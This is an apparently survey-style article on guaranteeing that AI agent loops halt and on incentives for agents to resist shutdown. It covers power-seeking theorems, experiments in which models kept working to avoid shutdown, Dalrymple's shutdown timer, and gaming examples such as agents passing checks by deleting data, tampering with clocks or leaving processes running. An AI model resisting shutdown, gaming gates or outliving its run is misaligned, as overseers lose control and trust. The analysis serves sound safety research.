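The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that every model call and tool call returns. If the coding agent runs a test suite that hangs, the agent stays on that step forever and the counter stops changing.

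The second is that each step continues the loop at most once. If each step instead splits the work between two copies of the loop, each with a cap of $n-1$, the program still halts, but it can take up to $2^n-1$ steps, which is over a million for $n=20$. A designer who lets agents start other agents therefore needs to use one counter for all of them or divide the remaining steps between them.

Liu also derives a bound on cost. With 20 steps and one model call per step at $0.01, a run costs at most $0.20. Because the history grows, the calculation has to use the price of the most expensive call, and it doesn't include any charges for tools.

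Shrivastava's proof for the drafting loop is even shorter. The program checks the cap in every round, and no setting can switch this check off. Any other stopping rule can only end the run earlier, so designers can add unreliable ones without weakening the guarantee. Stopping the loop when successive drafts had nearly the same meaning used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. A cap alone can't achieve this reduction because it doesn't detect when the work is finished.

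A cap can also hide a fault in a program. If the developers forget to give an agent the tool that means "finished", Liu's theorem still holds, but only because the cap ends every run of the loop. Liu wrote a checker that warns about this and similar faults, and it flagged 94.1% of 835 published agent configurations. When it read only the configuration files, about 54% of its warnings were correct. The rest were false alarms, often because the part that seemed to be missing was in the accompanying Python code.

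### Deadlines for tools and people

A designer can put a deadline on every call to avoid assuming that every call returns. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) does this for workflows that combine model calls, ordinary software and questions to people. Every loop needs a maximum number of passes, and every action needs an enforceable limit on time and cost. A question to a person needs a response deadline because the person may never answer. When a deadline passes, the workflow must either report failure or move to another step that has its own limit. It must not retry without a limit.

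The time and cost limits for the whole workflow are calculated from those of its parts. For steps in sequence, the limits add up. For a choice between two branches, the workflow takes the larger time limit and the larger cost limit. For steps in parallel, it takes the longest time limit and the sum of the cost limits. For a loop, the limits for one pass are multiplied by the maximum number of passes.

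Suppose the coding agent makes at most 20 passes, each with a model call of at most 60 seconds and a tool call of at most 120 seconds. The loop takes at most an hour, plus a little time for the program's own work. If the agent may then ask its user one question with a 24-hour deadline, the bound rises to 25 hours.

Shanghooshabad calls the resulting guarantee "bounded completion or failure". Every run either finishes or reports failure within the calculated time and cost, provided that something enforces the limits. A timeout in the agent's own program may not be enough. If the agent starts a job on a rented server and stops waiting after two minutes, the job can keep running and adding charges, so the service that runs it has to enforce a limit as well.

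### Repairs that restore spent budget

Long tasks often consist of several loops. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) arranges them in a graph, where each node is one piece of work and can start only after the nodes it depends on are done. A node has a worker (usually an agent), a budget of attempts and a "gate", a separate check that the worker cannot modify, such as a test suite. The gate checks the work after each attempt. The node is done if the work passes, and fails if the attempts run out.

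If nodes can only retry their own work, the total number of attempts is at most the sum of their budgets. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a design with similarly bounded recovery. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, its termination proof requires that a finished node stays finished.

But sometimes the fault lies in finished work. The coding agent might design a database, pass the checks on the design, and discover three nodes later that the design can't store what the program needs. Retrying the later node won't help, so Bhardwaj and colleagues allow "repair edges", through which a failed node can send work back to a finished one. That node and everything downstream of it then run again, with their attempts restored, because a node that had used all its attempts couldn't otherwise run again.

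This breaks the simple proof, which relied on the number of remaining attempts always falling. One might try to fix it by giving each node its own budget of repairs, just as each has its own budget of attempts. But suppose that one node writes code, another writes tests, and each may restart the other once. Suppose also that a restart refills all of a node's budgets, including its budget of repairs. The two can then continue as follows:

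| Event | Repairs left for the code node | Repairs left for the test node |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Code node fails and restarts the test node | 0 | 1 |
| Test node fails and restarts the code node | 1 | 0 |
| Code node fails and restarts the test node | 0 | 1 |

The last two events can alternate forever. Neither node ever exceeds its budget, but the run never ends.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead give the whole run a single budget of $R$ repairs, which nothing can refill. To prove that the run ends, they track the repairs left and the total attempts left across all nodes. They compare these pairs by repairs left, and use attempts left only to break ties.

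With five nodes, three attempts each and $R=2$, the run starts at $(2, 15)$. Each attempt lowers the second number, first to $(2,14)$, then to $(2,13)$. A repair may raise the second number back to 15, but it also lowers the first, so even a move from $(2,0)$ to $(1,15)$ is a decrease in this ordering. The pair can decrease only finitely many times before it reaches $(0,0)$. Adding the two numbers wouldn't work, because the same repair would raise the sum from 2 to 16.

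The bound follows directly. The first number can be 2, 1 or 0, and the nodes can make at most 15 attempts at each value, so the run has at most $3 \times 15 = 45$ attempts. In general, if node $v$ has $m_v$ attempts, the bound is

$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v .$$

The designers write all these numbers in a file before the run, so they know an upper bound before they spend anything. The true maximum may be lower. For example, if the five nodes form a chain and each repair restarts only the last two, the run has at most $15 + 2\times 6 = 27$ attempts.

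The proof requires that the number of remaining repairs never increase. Separate repair budgets would also work if restarts didn't refill them, with $R$ replaced by their sum. A crash can also refill a budget if the program keeps its count of used repairs in memory and restarts from zero when it resumes. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by counting repairs from a permanent log. When they removed this safeguard to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test ran endlessly instead of failing.

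### Limits that nothing enforced

A proof about a limit applies to a real system only if the software enforces that limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own software did not always enforce its limits. All 69 agent loops in their catalogue declared a maximum running time. The software checked this limit when it loaded the file, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards. But it compared the limit with the elapsed time only before each attempt, so it could not stop an attempt that was already under way. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, and ended only because of an unrelated default timeout in another part of the software.

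Most of the limits proved unusable once they were enforced. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. Attempts by real agents took a median of 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration worker that finished in 0.4 seconds.

Another limit was supposed to stop a run after several attempts without any change to the files. For agents that ran as separate programs, the software always compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run. After one early change, every later attempt appeared to have changed the files, so the limit never took effect.

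Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask, for each declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit may be declared but not enforced. A test can detect the deletion only if its worker is slow or persistent enough to reach the limit.

Even with the corrected time limit, a run can continue past its declared time. The worker must stop by then, and the software can reserve the last part of the declared time for notes that a later run can use. But a gate that has started is allowed to finish, because an incomplete check gives no verdict. By default the gate's own time limit equals the run's, so a run with a declared limit of one hour can take up to two.

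### Halting without finishing

The termination theorem holds even for a run that achieves nothing. In one case, Bhardwaj and colleagues observed a loop that used all its attempts and halted on every run, as they had proved it would, but the agent had never done any work. A configuration error made it exit immediately with empty output, which the log recorded as a series of failed attempts.

A node can report success only if its gate passes, even if the agent says it has finished, so the result is only as reliable as the gate. One gate in the catalogue checked that a set of accounts balanced and that every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, since an empty set of accounts balances. After repairing 47 faulty gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates on new work that they had deliberately spoiled by removing the content and keeping the structure.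 The gates accepted 14 of 60 examples.

A larger budget of attempts can make this problem worse, because bad work needs to get past the gate only once. Suppose an agent produces only bad work, and the gate wrongly accepts it 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. With three attempts, the chance of a false success is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. If two repairs each restart the node, the maximum rises to nine attempts and the chance to 37%. The cap on attempts therefore affects how far one can trust a report of success, as well as limiting the cost of a run.

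### Processes that outlast the run

The proofs cover the agent's loop but not the separate programs the agent can start. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that a background task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a process rather than the process itself. The agent can then report that it has stopped the task while the process keeps running.

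Some systems keep processes alive on purpose. In *Sema Code* (2026), the software moves a command that exceeds its time limit to a background manager, so that the agent can do other work during a long compilation, for example. The time limit then bounds only how long the agent waits, and the command can keep running.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more thorough way to stop a background task. The software sends a termination signal to the task's whole process group, which normally includes the programs the task started. It waits five seconds for them to shut down, then kills the task if it is still running. This does not stop a program that has moved to a different process group, or a job on another machine.

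Designers who want the guarantee to cover everything an agent starts would have to run it all inside an environment they can shut down as a unit, such as a virtual machine, and put separate limits on any outside services. Even then, the agent's changes to the outside world would remain. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant that can work on tasks in the background. Ending the conversation doesn't cancel those tasks, and cancelling a task doesn't undo what the task has already written to other services.

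## An agent that could be switched off early, under three objectives

An operator may switch an agent off before it finishes its task or reaches its cap. Whether the agent has a reason to prevent this depends on what it would lose, which depends heavily on how its objective treats the future.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits it mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom and calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious example. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument for self-preservation is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes this to imply that even an agent with a goal as simple as fetching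 coffee would treat survival as a subgoal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument in three steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Avoiding shutdown is a kind of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

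The argument doesn't assume any fear of death. It also doesn't tell us how much an agent would give up to keep running.

### The price of staying on

Suppose an agent earns one point per step for as long as it runs. There is a one-off 10% chance that someone is about to switch it off, after which it earns nothing. The agent can remove this risk by giving up 20 points, perhaps because disabling the switch takes time and computing power. If the rest of the run is worth $V$ points, the risk lowers the agent's expected score by $0.1V$, so resisting gives it a higher expected score when $V$ is more than 200.

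| Objective | Value of the future | Expected loss from the risk | Is resisting worth 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 100 | 10 | No |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Average reward | 1 per step, forever | 0.1 per step, forever | Yes, and so is any finite cost |
| Fixed end, 500 steps left | 500 | 50 | Yes |
| Fixed end, 100 steps left | 100 | 10 | No |

With discounting, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown if the discount factor is above 0.995. Designers who raise the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent will take on slower projects therefore also give it that reason. It never weakens, because the discounted future is worth 1,000 points whether the agent is at step 1 or step 10,000.

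Under average reward, the agent compares a long-run average of 1 with an expected average of 0.9. A one-time loss of 20 points, or even 20 million, does not change an average over an unlimited future. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, try to make the agent take the short run into account. Their algorithm maximises the average first, then uses short-run rewards to choose between policies with equal averages. An agent trained this way would no longer give up points without raising its average, but it would still give up any finite number of points to raise its average from 0.9 to 1.

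With a fixed end, an agent gains by resisting shutdown only while more than 200 steps remain. If the cap is 500 steps, it gains 30 points on average by resisting at the start, breaks even after 300 steps, and from then on does better to accept the risk. A cap of 200 steps or fewer would remove the incentive entirely. In general, the threshold is $C/p$ remaining steps for a shutdown risk $p$ and a cost $C$, so it falls to 20 if the agent is certain that someone is about to switch it off.

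Only the steps the agent would lose matter. If the operator will decide at step 400 of 500, only 100 steps are at stake, so the agent has no reason to give up 20 points, even at step 1.

The steady decline also depends on the agent earning points at a steady rate. If it instead gets all 500 points on the last step, for delivering a finished project, the risk lowers its expected score by 50 points at any time before delivery, so its incentive to resist does not decline until then.

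Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out the discounted case in which the agent risks being switched off at every step. Resisting always succeeds and removes the risk for good, but the agent loses $C$ points and one step's reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, resisting is worthwhile if $C$ is below 48.75. With a factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is about 3.7. With a factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, resisting isn't worth the lost reward even if $C$ is zero.

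With a fixed end and no discounting, the limit for a 1% risk of shutdown per step is about 400 points with 500 steps left and 36 with 100 left. With 14 steps left, resisting isn't worth the step it uses, even if it carries no other penalty. The limit falls faster than the number of steps because a shorter run has fewer points to lose and fewer chances to be ended early.

### A common end leaves the average with nothing to rank

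With a cap of 500 steps, the agent earns 480 points if it resists shutdown at the start and 450 on average if it doesn't. Combining the cap with average reward would remove this incentive to resist, but it would also remove every other incentive, because every policy has a long-run average of zero when all runs end in a zero-reward state.

The agent is then indifferent to shutdown only because it is indifferent to everything, including its task. Designers need a further criterion to get useful work from it. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of increasingly selective criteria. When every policy reaches a zero-reward end, the next criterion in the series is equivalent to total reward, so the 200-step threshold applies again.

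The tie also depends on all endings being worth the same to the agent. If the agent earns points forever for each file that still exists after the run, different endings have different long-run averages, and the criterion can rank policies again.

### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

The calculation assumed a goal that rewards staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common such goals are. They kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. For any assignment, they considered every way of rearranging the numbers among the states. An action "tends to" be optimal if, whatever the starting numbers, it is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as its alternatives are.

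Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and must stay forever in whichever state it chooses. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. To maximise average reward, the agent should choose the state with reward 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six possible orders and a room in the other four, so the agent should avoid shutdown in two thirds of cases. With nine rooms, the share is nine tenths.

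Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay forever, provided there is at least one other such state. Shutdown is one of these states, and an agent can't leave it, so these policies tend never to enter it. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's score.

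A related theorem holds for every discount factor but requires more symmetry in the environment. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the action with more options tends to be optimal. It also tends to give the agent more "power", which Turner and colleagues define as how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state that lets the agent choose between two states it can never leave has a power of 2/3.

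In these theorems, "most" means only at least half of the rearrangements. Saklakov cites them as showing that "almost all" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, a stronger claim than Turner and colleagues prove.

The average-reward theorem compares the places where an agent can remain forever. If every run ends in the same state, there is only one such place and nothing to compare. But the counting argument can still hold under discounting. Suppose one step remains, and the agent can spend it in any of nine rooms or go directly to the end. Either way, it then collects the end state's reward forever. The extra step is worthwhile if any room has a higher reward than the end state, which is again true for nine tenths of the rearrangements. The fixed end therefore limits the gain from continuing to one step's difference in reward, without changing the proportion of goals that favour continuing.

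### Trained agents and states that recur

Because developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals consistent with training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function for which its training behaviour is optimal, and that all such functions are equally likely. Their example is a version of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

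In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the agent reaches a new state from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unseen states, so swapping the rewards of two such states produces another goal that is equally likely.

Suppose shutdown has a reward of 30, and the only alternative is a room where the agent can stay forever for a reward of 2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 300 and shutdown worth 2, so the agent stays. The same swap works for any state whose expected discounted number of visits can exceed one. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of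 the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

If the state includes the elapsed time, no such states exist. Being in the room at step 40 is then a different state from being there at step 41, and the agent can visit each at most once, so $n=0$ and the theorem guarantees nothing.

A simpler version of the swap still works when there is no discounting and each of the agent's moves has only one possible result. Because no reward is negative, shutdown can be strictly the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of every state the agent could reach by continuing. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of these states gives the agent a reason to continue through that state. If the agent could reach nine states, at least nine tenths of these goals favour continuing (ignoring ties). If shutdown and the cap lead to the same terminal state, the agent collects that state's reward either way and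 can never lose by continuing.

The assumption that rewards are never negative is important here. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) points out that if every step has a negative reward and shutdown has none, an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that counting rearrangements is weak evidence of how an agent will behave. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the counting argument, most goals would favour entering Dreamland, so designers could neutralise the threat by giving agents access to it. But if a capable agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is not good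 evidence of what agents want.

The clock supports this objection. Adding the time to each state reduces Krakovna and Kramar's $n$ from, say, nine to zero, although the agent can still do the same things in the same rooms. A forecast of the agent's behaviour shouldn't depend so much on how someone labels the states.

Thorstad also rejects the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Listing more bad options, such as using the snake to scare children, hardly changes the chance that they walk away. Modern AI systems likewise learn general features of situations, so their training affects what they do in new ones.

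This is a strong objection to using $n/(n+1)$ as a probability. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among those they hope future work will relax. Gunter and colleagues study the opposite case, in which deployment closely resembles testing. They show that if every policy within $e$ of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than $N$ expected steps, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within $e/2$ of the best shuts down in fewer than $N+1$. The exception is a policy that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Good shutdown behaviour can therefore carry over to new conditions, but the proof covers only small changes.

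Training an agent not to resist shutdown can also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that an agent penalised when people notice it seeking power could learn to do so more discreetly.

Thorstad also objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An agent that could earn more points by staying on might similarly care about obeying its operators.

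How much this helps depends on the objective. Suppose the agent loses another 60 points for disobeying, so that it loses 80 in total by resisting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it already had no reason to resist. With 0.999, it still resists, because its expected loss from the risk of being switched off is 100 points. With a fixed end, the threshold for resisting rises from 200 steps to 800, so an agent with a 500-step cap never resists. Under average reward, no finite one-off penalty is enough to stop the agent from resisting. A continuing penalty of 0.2 points for each step it runs against its operators' wishes would be enough, because it would then average 0.8 by resisting and 0.9 by accepting the risk.

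Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues suggest that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture. In the calculation above, the agent gives up 20 points to disable one switch and doesn't need to do anything more.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 continued to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Shutdown would have left little work undone, but avoiding it also took the models very little effort. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google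 DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting after they received clearer instructions on how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour.

Tarsney defends a more limited form of instrumental convergence in reply to earlier papers by Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney uses finite decision trees, in which every path ends, no state recurs and the agent cares only about the final outcome. In this setting, some forms of power are still useful for most goals. But without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power, so the result predicts little unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

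The outcomes in such a tree can include events long after the agent has stopped running. Suppose an agent's goal is worth one point for each day that a website stays online over the next ten years, and the agent needs one more step to finish setting the site up. A 10% chance of shutdown before that step would lower its expected score by 365 points. Resisting shutdown at a penalty of 20 points would then be worthwhile, even though the agent is guaranteed to stop after that step.

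## A proposal to make an agent shut itself down on time

Stuart Russell's remark about coffee and death applies to agents that lose something by stopping. David Dalrymple (davidad) answered it in the title of a LessWrong post on 9 December 2022, "You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow". Dalrymple proposes to reward the agent for its task during a fixed period, then penalise it heavily if it is still running when the period ends, so that its best policy is to do the task and shut down. Dalrymple thinks the idea should be better known but doesn't claim it is new.

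### Reward that depends on the clock

The theorems on shutdown avoidance by Turner and colleagues assume that each state gives the same reward at every step, apart from discounting. One reason to assume this is that many other ways of weighting time make an agent go against its own plans. Suppose an agent always counts points from the step it is about to take in full and all later points at half. At step 1, it prefers 15 points at step 101 to 10 points at step 100, because it halves both. At step 100, it prefers the 10 points, because 10 is more than half of 15.

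Dalrymple points out that this problem doesn't arise if the reward depends on the time on the clock instead of the distance from the present. If points lose half their value from step 101 onwards, the agent prefers the 10 points at step 1 and still prefers them at step 100. The reward for each step can then be almost any function of the step number $t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the agent maximises the expected value of

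$$\sum_t R_t(s_t, a_t).$$

A time-limited reward function consists of a length and a reward rule for each step up to that length. Designers can join two of them by starting the second when the first ends. The shutdown timer is a long function that rewards the agent for doing the task, followed by a short one that penalises it for still running.

As with a hard cap, the agent's state has to include the time. In a small test from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent without this information always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps left to reach it.

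*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also treats a deadline mainly as a property of the agent's utility function rather than of its environment. It defines a fixed deadline as one where a given action is worth the same at any time before the deadline, and nothing the agent does afterwards affects its score. Once such a deadline passes, the agent is indifferent between working and stopping, whereas Dalrymple's penalty gives it a reason to stop.

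### The penalty and the bound

For example, a laundry-folding robot might have ten minutes, or 600 one-second steps, and earn between 0 and 1 point per step, so the most it can earn is $G = 600$. The designers choose a constant $C$ greater than one and subtract $CG$ points if the robot is still running at the deadline. With $C=100$, the penalty is 60,000 points.

Dalrymple proves that an optimal agent shuts down on time with probability at least $1-1/C$, provided that some policy is certain to do so. Let $q$ be the probability that the optimal policy is still running at the deadline. Even if it earns every available point, its expected score is at most $G - qCG$. The policy that is certain to shut down scores at least zero, because no step earns less than zero and it never incurs the penalty. The optimal policy must do at least as well, so

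$$G - qCG \ge 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q \le \frac1C .$$

For the robot, this gives a shutdown probability of at least 99%. The remaining 1% allows for the worst case, in which the only sure way to stop on time is to give up all 600 points. If the robot can fold laundry until the last second and then switch itself off with certainty, the optimal policy always shuts down. The same proof works for other reward ranges if $G$ is the length of the run times the difference between the highest and lowest reward per step, including the reward for being shut down.

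Because the penalty comes only at the deadline, the robot can work for the full ten minutes without losing anything. A penalty at every step would make it stop at once, which Gunter and colleagues describe as fairly safe but not very useful.

### Why this is a timer and not a button

With a shutdown button, a person decides when the agent stops, and the agent may be able to influence that decision. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a reward that would make an agent neither prevent nor cause a press of its button. According to Dalrymple, they reportedly gave up. A timer switches the agent from one reward to the other at step 600 whatever the agent does, so there is no decision to influence.

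Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if the agent's policy cannot affect its probability. They illustrate the problem with riggable events using a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It averages about 0.5 points per guest if it judges ages as well as it can, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband. A robot whose reward depends on a button has a similar reason to influence the button, but it can't influence the arrival of step 600.

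A timer doesn't make the agent accept an earlier shutdown. Dalrymple gives the example of a laundry robot that could protect itself from interference in two minutes. This would use a fifth of its time, so it could be worthwhile if the robot otherwise faced more than a 20% chance of early shutdown. Taking over the world would take at least a day, so the robot has no reason to begin. Dalrymple calls the timer a very limited kind of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and suggests that "bounded optimisation" may be a better term, because the operator has no say once the run has started.

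### When shutdown can fail

Real shutdown mechanisms can fail, so no policy may be certain to stop on time. Suppose the most reliable policy fails with probability $e$. Its expected score is at least $-eCG$, even if it earns nothing from the task. The optimal policy does at least as well, so $G-qCG \ge -eCG$, which gives $q \le e + 1/C$. An optimal agent therefore shuts down on time with probability at least

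$$1-e-\frac1C .$$

Raising $C$ brings this closer to $1-e$. But it also makes any further reduction in the risk of failure more valuable to the agent, because lowering that risk by $d$ is worth $dCG$ points. The figures for the laundry robot with $e = 0.1\%$ are as follows.

| $C$ | Penalty | Shutdown probability is at least | Value of removing the 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60,000 | 98.9% | 60 points |
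| 1,000 | 600,000 | 99.8% | 600 points |
| 10,000 | 6,000,000 | 99.89% | 6,000 points |

A perfect ten minutes of folding earns 600 points. With $C=10{,}000$, the robot would abandon the laundry if it could use the time to remove the last 0.1% of risk.

The robot might do this in ways its designers would dislike. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer warns that an AI whose main goal is to be shut down might start other powerful AI systems to make sure it has succeeded, or make major changes in the world to keep its shutdown plan from failing. TekhneMakre, a commenter on Dalrymple's post, raised a similar worry about the timer. An agent that isn't sure its shutdown will work has a reason to keep some influence over the world afterwards, so that something else can finish shutting it down.

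Dalrymple replied that designers could avoid setting $C$ so high that $1-1/C$ exceeds $1-e$, and guessed that the agent would then gain too little to justify building a successor. For a 0.1% risk, this rule allows $C$ to be as high as 1,000, where removing the risk is worth as much as the whole task. The reply therefore depends on such precautions taking substantial effort or resources. TekhneMakre objected that an agent that has finished its task with half a day left has nothing better to do with the time. Dalrymple agreed that combining the timer with satisficing (settling for a good enough score) might help. TekhneMakre also doubted that any policy could be certain to succeed, since a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly one.

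The penalty can even give the agent a reason to get its own button pressed. Suppose that at step 590 the robot's shutdown mechanism has a 0.1% chance of failing, while the operator's button always works. With $C=100$, an early press loses the robot at most 10 points and spares it an expected loss of 60.

### If the clock is wrong

An optimal agent that is uncertain about the time stops early. Another second of folding earns at most one point, so with a penalty of 60,000 points, it isn't worth even a 1-in-50,000 chance of reaching the deadline. If the clock may be up to 30 seconds slow, the robot should stop at about step 570, which loses it about 30 points.

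Another commenter objected that an agent unsure of the time would keep working in case its clock was wrong. This can happen after the deadline if the designers apply the penalty only once. An agent whose clock shows that the penalty has already been applied has nothing more to lose by running, and it may still gain points if the clock is fast and the deadline hasn't arrived. Dalrymple's construction allows the penalty period to last for any number of steps, so designers can keep giving the agent a reason to stop. A longer period also increases the total penalty for a failed shutdown, which strengthens the agent's motive to take excessive precautions.

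Dalrymple argues that an optimal agent wouldn't tamper with its own clock, because it would then miss the deadline and incur the penalty. This holds if the reward depends on the actual time. But if the software calculates the reward from the clock's reading, an agent that freezes the clock at step 599 can earn points indefinitely. The agent therefore must not be able to tamper with the clock that determines the reward.

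One commenter suggested that the agent might spend eternity trying to build a time machine to improve its past score. Dalrymple answered that the penalty for still running outweighs anything it could gain that way. The laundry robot could gain at most 600 points, against a penalty of 60,000.

### Successors, trade and imitation

The penalty applies if the agent itself is still running, but it doesn't cover other programs the agent has started. Suppose the laundry robot can start a helper that adds 5 points to its score, and giving the helper a time limit takes one step. The robot scores slightly higher if it leaves the limit out. It could therefore leave the helper running forever without having that as a goal, because its reward doesn't penalize it.

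Designers could count the agent as shut down only when everything it started has also stopped. That definition would have to cover copies on other machines and people the agent has hired. Dalrymple acknowledges that the timer doesn't remove every reason for the agent to do things with long-lasting effects, and claims only that it avoids the additional reasons an unlimited horizon creates.

Trade is one of the remaining reasons. John Wentworth, another commenter, imagined a laundry robot whose reward stops after ten minutes, in a world that also contains agents with long-term goals. One of those agents might help fold the laundry now in exchange for resources later, which could give the robot a reason to build a long-lived AI to gather them. Another commenter thought that a network of short-lived agents trading with each other might produce the same result without a single long-term planner.

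An agent that imitates people can also end up serving their long-term aims. If it earns points for writing emails as a particular executive would, good imitations will include emails that advance the executive's plans for the next decade, even if the agent itself doesn't care about the next decade.

A reward that depends only on what happens by the deadline doesn't measure whether the work lasts. One reader of the post gave the example of a skyscraper that will soon collapse because of a fault people can't detect. An agent rewarded only for the building's condition at the deadline has no reason to avoid such a fault.

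For long tasks, operators can chain several runs. Dalrymple endorsed a commenter's suggestion that an agent should pause by default when its time is up, while someone decides whether to restart it. This requires that training doesn't credit an earlier run for what a later run achieves, since that would bring back the long horizon. Dalrymple uses this pattern in the Open Agency Architecture, an earlier name for the plan described in *A list of core AI safety problems*. Its top-level agents run for a few days at a time, and people decide whether to redeploy them. Those agents assign most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits.

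### An agent that learns a different goal

The proof applies to an agent that maximises the designers' reward, but it can be extended to one that falls somewhat short. If a policy scores at most $d$ points less than the best one, the bound on its probability of failure rises by $d/(CG)$. With $C=100$, the bound for a robot that falls 60 points short rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But the shortfall has to be measured in the situations where the robot works, because a good average score in training doesn't guarantee a small shortfall there.

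Training may also produce what Dalrymple calls a mesa-optimiser, a system that pursues a goal of its own. It might shut down on time throughout training and then, in an unfamiliar situation, act on a goal with no time limit. Exact dynamic programming would guarantee an optimal policy, but Dalrymple considers it infeasible for most tasks with rich observations and many possible actions. Conitzer likewise warns that an AI may appear to pursue the right objective during evaluation but not in other conditions.

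In an exchange on *All of Tom DAVID's Comments + Replies*, David asked what would stop an agent from persuading people that respecting the timer was bad. Dalrymple answered that nothing in the reward depends on what happens after the timer expires, so the agent would have no reason to do this unless it had learned the wrong goal. Formal verification is supposed to rule out learning the wrong goal. Dalrymple went on to lead a research programme on this approach, and ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes its aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other agents within agreed limits. Until formal verification works for a particular agent, the 99% figure describes the reward and may not describe the agent's behaviour.

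### Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative

Armstrong and O'Rourke had already shown how to make an agent pursue one reward, $R$, up to a set time $t$ and another, $R'$, afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives a "corrective reward" equal to what it could have expected from continuing with $R$, minus what it expects from $R'$. The agent therefore loses nothing by the change and has no reason to prepare for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that its behaviour is optimal for $R$ up to the changeover and for $R'$ after it.

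One could use this method to build a shutdown timer by choosing an $R'$ that rewards being off. The agent would then stop on time, but until then it would plan as if its work would continue. Suppose the laundry robot can give up 50 points to buy equipment that earns an extra 0.05 points per step. Over 600 steps the equipment earns 30 points, so a robot with Dalrymple's timer doesn't buy it. If Armstrong and O'Rourke's model extends to 10,000 steps, the equipment would earn 500 points. Their robot buys it at the start, although it will switch objectives at step 600, because the corrective reward makes up for the lost earnings. The robot could acquire power over people for the same reason.

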